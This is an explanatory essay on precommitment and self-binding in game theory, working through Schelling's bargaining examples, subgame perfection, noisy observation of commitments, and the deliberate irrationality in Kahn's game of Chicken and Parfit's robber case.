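# Precommitment and self-binding: making oneself irrational, or becoming an agent that follows through

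## Why are some threats and promises not believed?

Precommitment, or self-binding, is a step a person takes now to limit or steer his own later choices. He may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, or change the condition in which he will choose. Economists, strategists and philosophers took up the subject largely because people try to influence one another by announcing what they will do later, and often everyone can see that the speaker will have no reason to do it when the time comes. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, discusses a government that threatens massive retaliation over a small encroachment and a kidnapper's prisoner who swears that he will not inform on his captor. In both cases the listener has good grounds for doubt even if the speaker is sincere.

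A threat is a declared intention to harm another person, at some loss to oneself, if that person does something or fails to do it. A promise is a declared intention to benefit another person at some loss to oneself, usually in return for something. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that the person making a threat bears this loss if the threat fails, while the person making a promise bears it if the promise succeeds. A threat or promise is credible when its audience has reason to expect that its maker will carry it out.

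### A threat: the demand game

Suppose a challenger can demand something a defender now enjoys, such as a strip of territory or a larger share of a joint business. If the challenger makes no demand, she gets 0 and the defender keeps 10. If she makes the demand, he either yields or fights. If he yields, she gets 5 and he keeps 4. If he fights, both get −10. The numbers represent how much each side values the outcome overall, including any pride or anger the defender would feel. Each side knows the other's numbers.

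Before the challenger moves, the defender announces that he will fight if she makes her demand. She can decide whether to believe him by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and using the answer to solve the one before it. The last decision is the defender's, and he faces it only after she has made the demand. At that point yielding gives him 4 and fighting gives him −10, so he yields. The challenger can work this out too, so she expects 5 from demanding and 0 from refraining. She therefore makes the demand and he yields, just as they would have without the announcement.

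If the challenger had expected a fight, she would have compared 0 with −10 and not challenged him. The defender would have kept 10 instead of 4, without a fight. Schelling observed that the threat, rather than its fulfilment, achieves the goal, so a threatener who is more certain to follow through is less likely to have to.

The challenger does not need to be certain of a fight to be deterred. If she puts the chance at *p*, a demand is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* to her, or 5 − 15*p*, which is negative once *p* passes one third. A defender whom others think more than one-third likely to fight is therefore safe. A defender who is only slightly likely to fight does worse than one who always yields. At a chance of one in five, the challenger still demands, because a demand is worth 2 to her, and the defender can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10, or 1.2, compared with 4 from always yielding.

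Game theory did not always have a rule that excludes empty threats. Its best-known solution concept, the equilibrium that John Nash defined in 1951, lets them through. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing his own plan while the others keep theirs. To look for one, the analyst treats the players as if they handed in complete instructions before play began (the challenger's payoff comes first):

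| | Defender's plan: yield if she demands | Defender's plan: fight if she demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger demands** | 5, 4 | −10, −10 |
| **Challenger refrains** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the challenger to refrain from making a demand and the defender to plan to fight. She would do worse by making one. He would gain nothing by planning to yield instead, because without a demand he never has to carry out his plan and gets 10 either way. It is also an equilibrium for her to make a demand and him to plan to yield, and Nash's definition gives no reason to prefer it to the first.

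Subgame perfection supplies the missing condition. A subgame is, roughly, the rest of the game from some decision onwards, treated as a game in its own right. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. This means no player's plan can include a step he would not want to take if he got there. The defender's choice after a demand is a subgame with one player. Fighting is the wrong choice there, so subgame perfection rules out the equilibrium that depends on it and leaves the one in which the defender yields to a demand.

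Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the refinement owes a good deal to Schelling. John von Neumann had argued in 1928 that any game can be reduced to a single round of sealed instructions like the table above. That reduction hides the order of events, and so hides any problem about what a person will want to do afterwards. Reinhard Selten, the economist who worked out subgame perfection, noted in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, which the general theory of the day had assumed away. Myerson finds a similar debt in John Harsanyi's work, since Harsanyi's first published sign of interest in this branch of the theory was a reply to Schelling's criticism.

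Many threats are credible because the party making them would want to carry them out. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be describing what it would have an incentive to do anyway. Schelling distinguished such cases from threats to do what one would have no incentive to do. In Slantchev's deliberately simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockades the island and the Soviet Union must decide whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States would rather fight than back down. The Soviet Union can see this, so it prefers to stay away. The defender in the demand game would be in the same position as the United States if yielding were worth −12 to him instead of 4.

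Whether a defender's threat to fight is believable therefore depends on whether the defender would rather fight than yield. The harm to the challenger does not affect that preference, so a defender cannot make an empty threat believable by making it more terrible. Schelling thought that a threat could be too large only in the sense that its size might make it harder to believe. A threat also does not have to involve more damage to its target than to the person making it. In one of his examples, a driver threatens to smash a new car into someone else's old one, and the threat may well succeed if the other driver believes it.

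### A promise: the two farmers

Promises can fail in the same way. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retells David Hume's story of two farmers, one whose crops will be ready next week and one whose crops will be ready in a fortnight. Each would do better if they harvested both crops together than if they worked alone. The farmer with the late crop has to decide first whether to help with the early crop, in the hope that his neighbour will return the help a week later, or stay at home.

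Gauthier gives no figures, but these fit his description. Receiving help raises a farmer's payoff by 10, and giving it lowers his payoff by 4. Both farmers get 0 if neither helps and 6 if both do. If only the late farmer helps, he gets −4 and the early farmer gets 10.

By the time the early farmer has to choose, his crop is in the barn. He gets 6 if he returns the help and 10 if he doesn't. Helping is now "a pure cost" to him, in Gauthier's phrase, so he does not help. The late farmer can foresee this. He expects to end up with −4 if he helps and 0 if he doesn't, so he stays in his own fields. He would have helped if he had thought the chance of being helped in return was better than 40 per cent. Both men harvest alone and get 0, when both could have had 6.

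An obvious reply is that neighbours have to go on living with each other. Gauthier's story shuts this out. The early farmer is selling his land after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again, and he is indifferent to the other man's welfare. Real farmers are seldom so placed. The stipulations remove reputation and affection, which often do make promises credible, in order to show what happens when neither is there to help. They also remove bluffing: the early farmer is a poor deceiver and his neighbour a good judge of sincerity. He could still give a sincere assurance, one might think, but to do that he would have to intend to keep it, and Gauthier argues that a man who believes himself rational cannot intend what he knows he will have sufficient reason not to do. (He writes "assurance" where others write "promise" in order to leave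 morality out of a question about rationality.)

Meeting again is not always enough to make a promise believable. Myerson considers two people who play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game each player does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual friendliness to mutual aggression. One player would like to promise to be friendly in the second round if the other is friendly in the first. With Myerson's payoffs, the other player should accept this offer if she believes it, because she would give up 20 in the first round to gain 30 in the second. But the second round is the last, so the player who made the promise will do better by being aggressive then, and the offer fails just as the early farmer's does.

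Failed threats and failed promises hurt different people. In the demand game, the challenger gains when the defender's threat is empty, because she gets 5 instead of 0. In the harvest game, nobody gains from the early farmer's unreliability, and he would give up anything short of 6 to become reliable. The other party therefore usually has reason to help someone bind himself to a promise, and to obstruct someone trying to bind himself to a threat. Schelling remarks that in the kidnapping case, captor and prisoner may both search desperately for a way to bind the prisoner to silence, and find none.

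### Before and after

Both games contain a conflict between what is good *ex ante* and what is good *ex post*. Ex ante, before the threat or promise has had its effect, the defender benefits from being someone who will fight, and the early farmer from being someone who will help. Ex post, when all that remains is to carry out the threat or promise, fighting and helping would leave them worse off. Schelling gives an example from company law. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It looks like a liability once somebody sues, but the corporation needed it to do business in the first place, because nobody lends to a borrower who can't be taken to court.

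The defender and the farmer each keep the same preferences throughout. The defender always ranks 10 above 4 and 4 above −10, but the outcomes he can still reach change.

Self-binding is also useful when no opponent or partner is involved, for people whose own wishes change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who makes a plan and then no longer wants to follow it as the dates approach. If he foresees this, he can precommit his later decisions or, if he has no means of doing so, choose only plans that he will actually carry out. Strotz took his epigraph from the story of Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them.

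The two uses entered economics independently and at almost the same time. Schelling's article came out in the *American Economic Review* in June 1956, and Strotz's in the 1955–1956 volume of the *Review of Economic Studies*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had thought of the idea of commitment in graduate school, while reading reviews of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book he had not read. He then spent five years on foreign aid and related work before he could do anything with the idea.

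The two uses need different things to work. A step meant to change what other people do must be visible to them, while a step against one's own later wishes can be entirely private. Schelling called a commitment that the other side cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility". The uses also differ in that nobody has to carry out a successful threat, whereas the rope had to hold Ulysses while he pulled at it.

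The defender and the early farmer have broadly two remedies. One is to change, in advance, either the situation or the state of mind in which they will choose. If the defender arranges to forfeit 15 if he yields, yielding is worth −11 to him, and fighting, at −10, becomes the better choice. A forfeit of 5 for breaking his word would likewise make keeping it the better choice for the farmer. Schelling's devices, such as the bet with a third party and the burned bridge, work this way. More drastically, the defender could get drunk or work himself into a rage, so that when the demand comes he is in no state to compare 4 with −10.

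The other remedy is to be an agent that does what it said it would do, while thinking clearly, with every option still open and no penalty for doing otherwise. Gauthier defends this remedy for the farmer. He treats attempts to change the situation as an evasion that will almost certainly leave the farmer worse off than a simple, sincere assurance would. The objector he imagines in the article maintains that returning the help is still irrational, however much the farmer stands to gain by becoming a man who would return it.

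## How can giving up options make a bargainer stronger?

If a bargainer's opponent knows he can still back down, she can hold out until he does. If he visibly loses that ability, his position is stronger, because she has to choose between his terms and no agreement. Schelling (1960) collected many ways of bringing this about in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A bargainer who uses them changes his situation but reasons as well as he did before.

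### A bet on the price of a house

A buyer would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller would accept that price if she had to. Telling her that $16,000 is his limit does him no good, because she knows he would go higher. Schelling asks how the buyer could make the statement true. He could move his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price.

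Suppose instead that he makes a recorded, enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The house is worth $20,000 to him, but paying more than $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he will refuse to do it. Once he shows the seller the bet, she can sell for $16,000 or not sell, and she will sell unless she is angry enough to keep the house out of spite. The buyer then forfeits nothing and comes out $4,000 ahead.

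Schelling shows later in the book that a forfeit binds only if it exceeds what the person would gain by backing down. If the buyer's forfeit were $2,000, the seller could hold out for a price just under $18,000, because the buyer would still gain a little after paying the forfeit. In the demand game, the defender would gain 14 by backing down, so the forfeit of 15 is just large enough, but 10 would be too small.

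The seller can respond by finding the third party, offering him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threatening to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. He collects nothing from a sale at $16,000, so even $100 is better for him than refusing. Once he agrees, buyer and seller are back where they started. In Schelling's analysis, the bet is weak because the forfeit only transfers money from one person to another, and whoever has a claim to it can trade the claim away. The buyer needs a third party who is hard to reach, or so many third parties that nobody could bring them all together. Schelling also imagines firms that specialise in holding such claims and whose business depends on never renegotiating.

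A threat backed by a bet is even easier to undo. Suppose the defender will owe a third party 15 if he yields, and the challenger makes her demand anyway. If he fights, both players get −10 and the third party gets nothing. All three would be better off if the third party sold the defender a release from the bet, and the defender alone would pay up to 14 for one. A challenger who expects the third party to sell can ignore the bet from the start.

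### Bridges, reputations, agents and machines

Burning a bridge removes the option of retreat, so no one can undo the commitment by buying back a claim. Slantchev models a crisis in which two states each choose whether to escalate. Both get 0 if neither does and −5 if both do. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most reasonable, each state escalates with probability one fifth and expects a payoff of −0.2. If one state first destroys its own means of holding back, the other does better to hold back and get −1 than to escalate and get −5, so the first state gets 1.

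By the same reasoning, a commander should leave his enemy a way to retreat. Slantchev contrasts Xenophon, who wanted to do this, with the Trojans of the *Iliad*, who kept trying to burn the ships the Greeks could have sailed home in.

Staking a reputation works more like the bet, since the bargainer can still give way but loses more by doing so. A union that deals with many firms can announce its wage demand in public, so that retreating would weaken it in all its other negotiations. The tactic depends on others seeing the retreat, so a firm can counter it by getting both the opening demand and the settlement kept secret.

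Schelling adds that a large threat is easier to believe if the person making it can divide it into smaller ones. If a government threatens to end all aid to a country over misused funds, the country may not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt both sides. If the government instead cuts the aid slightly after each misuse, it has an obvious reason to make the first cuts, which is to show that it will make the later ones.

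A bargainer can also hand the decision to someone else. If a statute limits what American negotiators may concede, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, the other side gains nothing by pressing them for more. An agent may have different incentives from the person he represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it has to protect its reputation in later claims. Delegation fails if the other side does not believe in it. Slantchev gives the example of a totalitarian leader who refuses to accept that a legislature constrains an American president. If the legislature does constrain the president, the two sides may reach the deadlock that delegation was meant to prevent.

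An automatic response leaves nobody a decision to make when the time comes. A time lock on a bank vault protects the manager from threats because he cannot open the vault. But if retaliation against a missile attack is fully automatic, a false alarm ends in disaster. Slantchev observes that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to a satellite falling into the atmosphere.

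### What a commitment needs in order to work

In May 1957, striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations. A driver at the controls had to stop, because he was able to and the strikers might not move. Schelling suggests that the driver could have set the train to a slow forward speed, climbed down where everyone could see him, walked through the station, and got back on when the train caught up. With no one at the controls, the strikers would have had to move. They could have prevented this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, as long as they could tell the driver before he left his cab.

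A commitment has to be irrevocable, or at least too hard to revoke in time. The strikers' lock would be useless if they kept a spare key. Loopholes also weaken a commitment, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like an excuse not to carry it out, and the target can foresee this. Schelling therefore advises tying a threat to visible acts and leaving little to judgement. The trigger may even have to be something unimportant in itself, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it.

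The other side must also learn of the commitment and understand it, so a potential victim can defend himself by being out of reach. A racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he cannot find. Schelling mentions a perhaps impractical law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, leaving the kidnapper nobody to ask for a ransom. But being out of reach helps only if the threatener knows about it before he commits himself. If he is already committed when his message fails to arrive, both sides suffer.

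Timing matters for the same reason. The strikers had to lock themselves in before the driver climbed down. In the demand game, the defender has to bind himself before the challenger makes her demand or commits to making it. After that, his commitment can only guarantee the fight.

A threat must also leave its target better off if she complies than if she refuses. The defender has to commit to fighting if she makes the demand and to leaving her alone if she doesn't. If he were bound to fight in either case, she would have no reason to hold back. Schelling notes that a government cannot get spies to come forward just by threatening to hunt them relentlessly. It also has to promise immunity to those who give themselves up.

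### How certain does the fight have to be?

In the demand game, a one-third chance of a fight is enough to deter the challenger. This threshold is her possible gain divided by the sum of her possible gain and loss, or 5/(5 + 10). An imperfect commitment device can therefore be good enough. A burned bridge that the defender could rebuild half the time would still deter her.

A defender who binds himself to fight any demand also takes a risk, because the challenger may miss or misunderstand the commitment and make her demand anyway. Let *k* be the chance that this happens. He gets 10 if she holds back and −10 if she doesn't, so he can expect 10(1 − *k*) − 10*k*, or 10 − 20*k*. A flexible defender, who always yields, gets 4, so the commitment is worth making only if *k* is below 30 per cent. If one challenger in ten misses it, the defender can expect 8, but if four in ten do, he can expect only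 2.

He can do better with a device that forces him to fight in, say, 35 per cent of cases and otherwise leaves him free to yield. A challenger who understands this expects 5 − 15 × 0.35, or −0.25, from a demand, so she still stays away. When a challenger misses the commitment, the defender now gets −0.9 on average instead of −10. With *k* at 40 per cent he can expect 5.64 overall, compared with 2 if he commits to fighting every time and 4 if he stays flexible. The weaker commitment is better than staying flexible as long as *k* is below about 55 per cent.

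Using a similar game, Schelling also concluded that when a threat may fail, its maker should choose the smallest probability of punishment that still deters. He pointed out that this argument relies on a special assumption that the risk of failure doesn't depend on the size of the threat. If some challengers want the prize more than others, a 35 per cent chance of a fight will deter fewer of them than a 70 per cent chance, so the defender has reason to go somewhat above the minimum.

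### The threat that leaves something to chance

The defender cannot produce a 35 per cent chance of a fight by announcing that he might fight. If the choice remains his, the challenger knows what he will choose. The uncertainty has to come from something the defender does not fully control. Schelling called such a threat "the threat that leaves something to chance". His simplest example is two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, he is not believed. He is more persuasive if he starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over, but this endangers him too.

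Schelling had nuclear deterrence in mind. If a government's threat to start a general war over a small act of aggression would not be believed, the government can deter more credibly by fighting a limited war, which false alarms, panic or misread intentions might turn into a general war that neither side chose. If the limited war creates a one-in-twenty risk of general war and the aggressor continues anyway, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance that both sides will avoid general war. Schelling therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down anyone roped to him.

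The method is particularly useful for making someone stop what he is doing. A threatener who wants to deter an action can arrange his response and wait, but one who wants to compel an action often has to begin the punishment and continue until the other side complies. This is senseless if the punishment is certain death for both. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong combination comes up. Its owner cannot switch it off until the other side has met his demands. If the risk is 1 per cent a week, both sides face a risk of almost 10 per cent over ten weeks of delay. The risk must be small enough for the owner to bear while his opponent is complying, and large enough that his opponent does not want to wait.

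Few real crises work like the box. If the person who created the risk can also end it, his opponent may wait for him to lose his nerve, and Schelling accepts that a contest of nerves is then likely. His evidence that shared risk changes what governments do is also thin. He wrote that, in his opinion, the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, but he did not try to rule out other explanations.

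### Does the commitment survive a blurred view?

The 30 per cent threshold allows for challengers who miss the commitment altogether. A different difficulty arises when the other side does look but cannot be quite sure of what she sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in her observation eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game simple enough to show the reasoning. A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower does the same (the leader's payoff comes first):

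| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best to copy the leader. The leader gets more from C whatever the follower does, so if they choose at the same time, both play C and he gets 3.20. If the follower can see his choice before making hers, he plays S, she copies him, and he gets 4.80. He therefore gains 1.60 by committing himself.

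Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is certain that he plays S, she must treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. But then he could switch to C and collect 6.40, because she would still play S. She therefore cannot be certain that he plays S. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, both play C, just as they would if she had seen no signal.

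The same thing happens in the demand game if the defender's device costs him something to set up. If the challenger were certain that the defender always bought the device, the challenger would dismiss any sign that he hadn't, so the defender could save the expense by not buying it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. With 1 per cent noise, Huck and Müller's game has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and about half the time after a signal of C. She no longer dismisses a signal of C, because it is as likely to be correct as to be an error. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, so he loses almost nothing to the noise.

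Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one of the outcomes possible when commitments are clearly observed can still nearly be reached when observation is slightly noisy. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that this result fails in a setting where the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets its price.

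In Huck and Müller's experiment, students played the game five times, each time with a new partner, and 20 of them were leaders at each level of noise. With a perfect signal, 15 leaders chose S in the first round and 14 in the last. The number rose from 13 to 19 with 1 per cent noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10 per cent noise. At 10 per cent, the first round roughly fit Bagwell's prediction, but the last did not. The students were economics undergraduates playing one particular game, but at both levels of noise the leaders moved towards commitment as they gained experience.

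A similar problem arises when the follower must pay to see the leader's move. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games even a small cost of looking gives the players the same payoffs as if the move were invisible. A follower who is certain what the leader has done will not pay to look, so the leader has no reason to choose a move for the follower to see. As with noise, this result can change if the players can randomise. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, describes contests in which the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and finds a randomised equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

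Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object to the assumption behind all the negative results that the follower is certain about a move she has not seen. Real people are rarely so sure of one another's preferences or good sense. As long as she has some doubt about the leader's move and knowing it would affect what she does, she has a reason to look, and the leader can gain by making a move she can see. In one example, the leader does not know whether the follower can observe him. He commits himself if the chance that she can is at least three quarters, and does not if it is two thirds or less.

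The most dangerous challenger for the defender in the demand game is therefore one who already feels sure that the defender will yield. She does not check whether he has made it impossible for himself to yield, and every challenger like her counts towards the 30 per cent.

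## Why would a rational person get drunk before a confrontation?

In an engineered lapse, a bargainer deliberately and briefly impairs his own judgement with drink, drugs or rage, whereas a bet, a burned bridge or a statute leaves it intact. The defender in the demand game would decide to do this while sober, because of the effect he expected it to have on the challenger.

The idea depends on Schelling's claim, early in *The Strategy of Conflict*, that being rational, and being seen to be rational, is not always an advantage in a conflict. An opponent can influence a rational person by threatening him, but threats are often less effective against madmen and small children.

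### Suspending one's own judgement

Schelling wrote that it may be "perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". For readers who objected to that wording on philosophical grounds, he suggested that one might wish instead for the power to suspend certain rational abilities in particular situations. He thought people have this power, within limits, because he saw rationality as a collection of attributes rather than a single deep property of a person. Some of these attributes are external, such as a hearing aid, a reliable postal service or the good sense of one's agents. Each can fail without the others. He remarked that Hitler, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor might all count as irrational, but in different ways.

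A person who fears extortion might therefore protect himself by "drugging his brain", by conspicuously moving somewhere remote, by getting his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. Schelling treated these four as equivalent, and all of them leave the extortionist with a victim who will not pay, but they work differently. The man in the remote cabin would pay if the threat reached him, and the man with the broken hand would pay if he could sign. The drugged man may hear the threat and have the money, but threatening him no longer has any effect.

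Drugging oneself has some practical advantages over the other three. A man who responds to no threats is protected even against demands he did not foresee, whereas if he only breaks his hand so that he can't sign cheques, the extortionist can ask for jewellery instead. A drug also works quickly and wears off, and it involves no third party whom the extortionist could pay to cancel the arrangement, as the seller of the house could pay to have the buyer's bet cancelled.

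Schelling had little evidence that anyone does this, and he admitted it was second-hand. He had heard that inmates of mental hospitals often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, traits that protect them from discipline and help them coerce others. Some adopt a careless attitude toward their own injury and threaten to cut a vein unless they get what they want. Others cultivate an inability to hear or understand, or a reputation for losing control so often that punishing them would be pointless.

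### The driver who arrives drunk

The best-known example of deliberately making oneself irrational comes from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. In *On Escalation* (1965), Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a prominent American nuclear strategist, described how a skilful player might win. The player gets into his car very drunk and throws whisky bottles out of the window to show everyone his condition. He wears very dark glasses, so he plainly cannot see much. Once the car is moving fast, he pulls off the steering wheel and throws that out too. If his opponent is watching, the player has won. Kahn added that the player has a problem if his opponent is not watching, or if both try the same thing.

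The three devices in the story serve different purposes. Throwing out the wheel is like burning a bridge, and a sober man with perfect eyesight could do it. The drink and the glasses matter only while the driver can still steer. The drink makes him less likely to swerve in time even if he wants to. The glasses keep him from seeing his opponent throw out a steering wheel, so that tactic cannot frighten him.

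A drunk driver who might still swerve can give his opponent reason to swerve first, as long as he is unreliable enough and his opponent knows it. The payoffs in Slantchev's crisis game have the same structure as Chicken, so we can use them here. Each driver gets −5 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one keeps going, he gets 1 and the other gets −1. Suppose that the drunk driver has a 30 per cent chance of failing to swerve. The other driver then expects −0.3 from swerving and 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.8, from keeping going. He should swerve whenever the chance that the drunk driver keeps going is above one in five.

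People often tell the story as though Kahn had recommended the tactic. He did have a name for the general idea, "rationality of irrationality". In extracts from *On Escalation* collected by the Hudson Institute, which Kahn set up, he applies the term to bargaining tactics and crises in which a person can do better by behaving irrationally, or by leading others to expect that he will. But he also observes there that the public had come to expect its leaders to be cool and rational in a nuclear crisis, and had become hostile to rash bravery.

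A 1965 review in The New York Review of Books quotes Kahn at more length on Chicken. He thought that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm would probably get a very bad bargain, so he did not advise governments to stay out of such contests. But he also thought that governments that kept playing might well end up in a war, because over time the danger could come to seem less real than the prestige they were winning and losing. He considered even slow, step-by-step escalation a dangerous strategy to rely on. The drunk driver illustrates how an advantage can arise, but Kahn mostly advised governments to keep calm.

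### The father and the robber

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case, "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", in which the lapse is much harder to dismiss as bravado. A man breaks into a house where the owner keeps gold in a safe. He hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders the owner to open the safe and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he has the gold within five minutes.

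If the owner hands over the gold, he and his children could still tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, so the robber will have a reason to kill them all before driving away. If he refuses, the robber may well kill one child to convince him that the others are in danger. The owner thinks it very likely that the whole family will die either way.

He has read *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he has at hand a drug that makes a person very irrational for a short time. He drinks some before the robber can stop him, and within seconds he is reeling about the room. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so the robber should kill them. The robber tortures him to get the gold. He cries out that the pain is agony and asks for more. Nothing the robber does will now get the safe open, so he can only run and hope to escape the police.

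The drug works because the robber would shoot the first child only to frighten the father into opening the safe, and the drugged father cannot be frightened. Parfit adds that the robber also has less reason to kill the father as a witness, since a man in this state is unlikely to write down the car's number. This protection is limited, because the children are still sober and could remember the number. Parfit acknowledges that the father might hurt himself or the children before the police arrive, but thinks this risk is small compared with the risk of being murdered, since the father has no gun. He concludes that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, even though he considers what the father does under its influence very irrational.

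This works only if several details are right. The robber sees the father drink, and the torture lets him check that the effect is real. The drug takes effect within seconds, before he has shot anyone, and only has to last until the police come. If the house were so remote that nobody would come for a week, the robber could tie the father up and repeat his threat when the drug wore off. The robber also has to remain rational, because one who shot people out of frustration would be more dangerous to a father who laughed at him than to one who opened the safe.

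The father takes the drug after the robber has made his threat, whereas the defender in the demand game had to bind himself before the challenger made her demand. The father can act later because the robber, unlike the challenger, can still drop his threat and leave without losing anything more, so the father can still influence his decision.

### Not understanding, not caring and not being in control

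Drink can stop a person from taking in a threat, change what he wants, and make his actions erratic. Schelling's hospital inmates used all three effects. A patient who cultivates deafness does not take in the threat, one who is careless of injury does not mind it, and one who keeps losing control would do the forbidden thing whatever the staff threatened.

Two of these effects match precommitment devices that the social theorist Jon Elster lists in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). One is induced ignorance, in which a person arranges not to know something that would affect his later choice. The other is induced passion, in which he works himself into an emotional state so that he will act on it. Seneca gives an early example of induced ignorance in his treatise on anger. After winning the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters to his rival Pompey from men who had apparently been hostile or neutral,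 and he burned them. Seneca says Caesar was usually moderate in his anger but preferred to avoid any possibility of it.

Someone who faces extortion can gain by being ignorant, because a threat he never hears cannot influence him, provided that the extortionist realises this before acting. Ignorance doesn't help the defender in the demand game. If he is too drunk to notice that the challenger has taken the strip of territory, she keeps it, just as if he had yielded. He has to notice the demand and care enough to fight, and anger could make him care. If he works himself into such a rage that yielding feels like −12, he will prefer the fight at −10. Once he calms down, he will rank the outcomes as he did before. That is too late to help a challenger who has already made her demand, but she may be able to wait until he is calm before making it, since the territory will still be there the next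 day.

The father in Parfit's example is also a case of changed wants. He understands the threat and even repeats the parts that ought to terrify him, but he draws the wrong conclusion from them. His reeling about matters only as evidence that the drug has taken hold. If he had fallen unconscious instead, the robber still could not have opened the safe, but then the father's failure to take in the threat would have protected the gold.

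The drunk in Chicken relies on bad eyesight and slow reactions and, unlike the father, gives no sign of wanting to die. His drinking is like rocking the boat in Schelling's example, since it creates a risk of disaster that he does not fully control and that he shares with the other driver.

Sometimes the other side cannot tell which effect is at work and does not need to. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. They might mean that he no longer cares what happens to him or that he cannot control what he does, and the householder has the same reason to pay in both cases.

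### What drinking costs the defender

Deliberately impairing one's judgment has drawbacks that a bet or a burned bridge does not. A drunk defender may start a fight with a challenger who has demanded nothing. Drinking also brings headaches, embarrassment and bad decisions about other matters.

Suppose that the challenger sees that the defender is drunk and decides not to make her demand. Let *e* be the chance that he fights her anyway, and *d* how much being drunk harms him. He gets 10 if he leaves her alone and −10 if he fights her, minus *d* either way, so he expects 10(1 − *e*) − 10*e* − *d* = 10 − 20*e* − *d*. If he stays sober, she makes her demand, he yields, and he gets 4.

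Suppose *d* is 1. If there is a one-in-ten chance that he will start a fight, he expects 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and drinking is worthwhile. If the chance is three in ten, he expects 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, and he would do better to stay sober and give way. The break-even chance is one in four. If *d* is more than 6, drinking makes him worse off even if he is certain not to start a fight, because he has only 6 to gain.

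These figures assume that his drunkenness deters her, but his unprovoked fights also weaken the deterrent. Holding back was worth 0 to her against a sober defender with a commitment device, but against a drunk it is worth −10*e*, because he may attack her anyway. If *q* is the chance that he fights when she makes her demand, making it is worth 5 − 15*q* to her. She holds back only if this is less than −10*e*, so *q* must be above 1/3 + 2*e*/3. That threshold is one third, as before, if he never starts a fight, 40 per cent if *e* is one in ten, and half if *e* is one in four.

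A drunk who is equally likely to fight whether or not she makes her demand gives her no reason to hold back. If he fights 60 per cent of the time in both cases, she expects −4 if she makes the demand and −6 if she doesn't, so she makes it. If he is certain to fight in both cases, she is indifferent between them. She is deterred by how much her demand raises the chance of a fight, and being wild in general makes that increase smaller.

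Drinking also works less well than a sober defender's device when challengers may not notice it. In the earlier calculation, a reliable, costless device was still worth having if up to 30 per cent of challengers missed it. Take a drinker with *e* at one in ten and *d* at 1 who always fights when challenged, and let *k* again be the chance that the challenger fails to notice his condition. His expected payoff is 8(1 − *k*) − 10*k* − 1, or 7 − 18*k*, which is better than 4 only if *k* is below one in six. A defender who has a bridge he can burn should therefore burn it and stay sober, and drink only if, like Parfit's father, he has no other device available.

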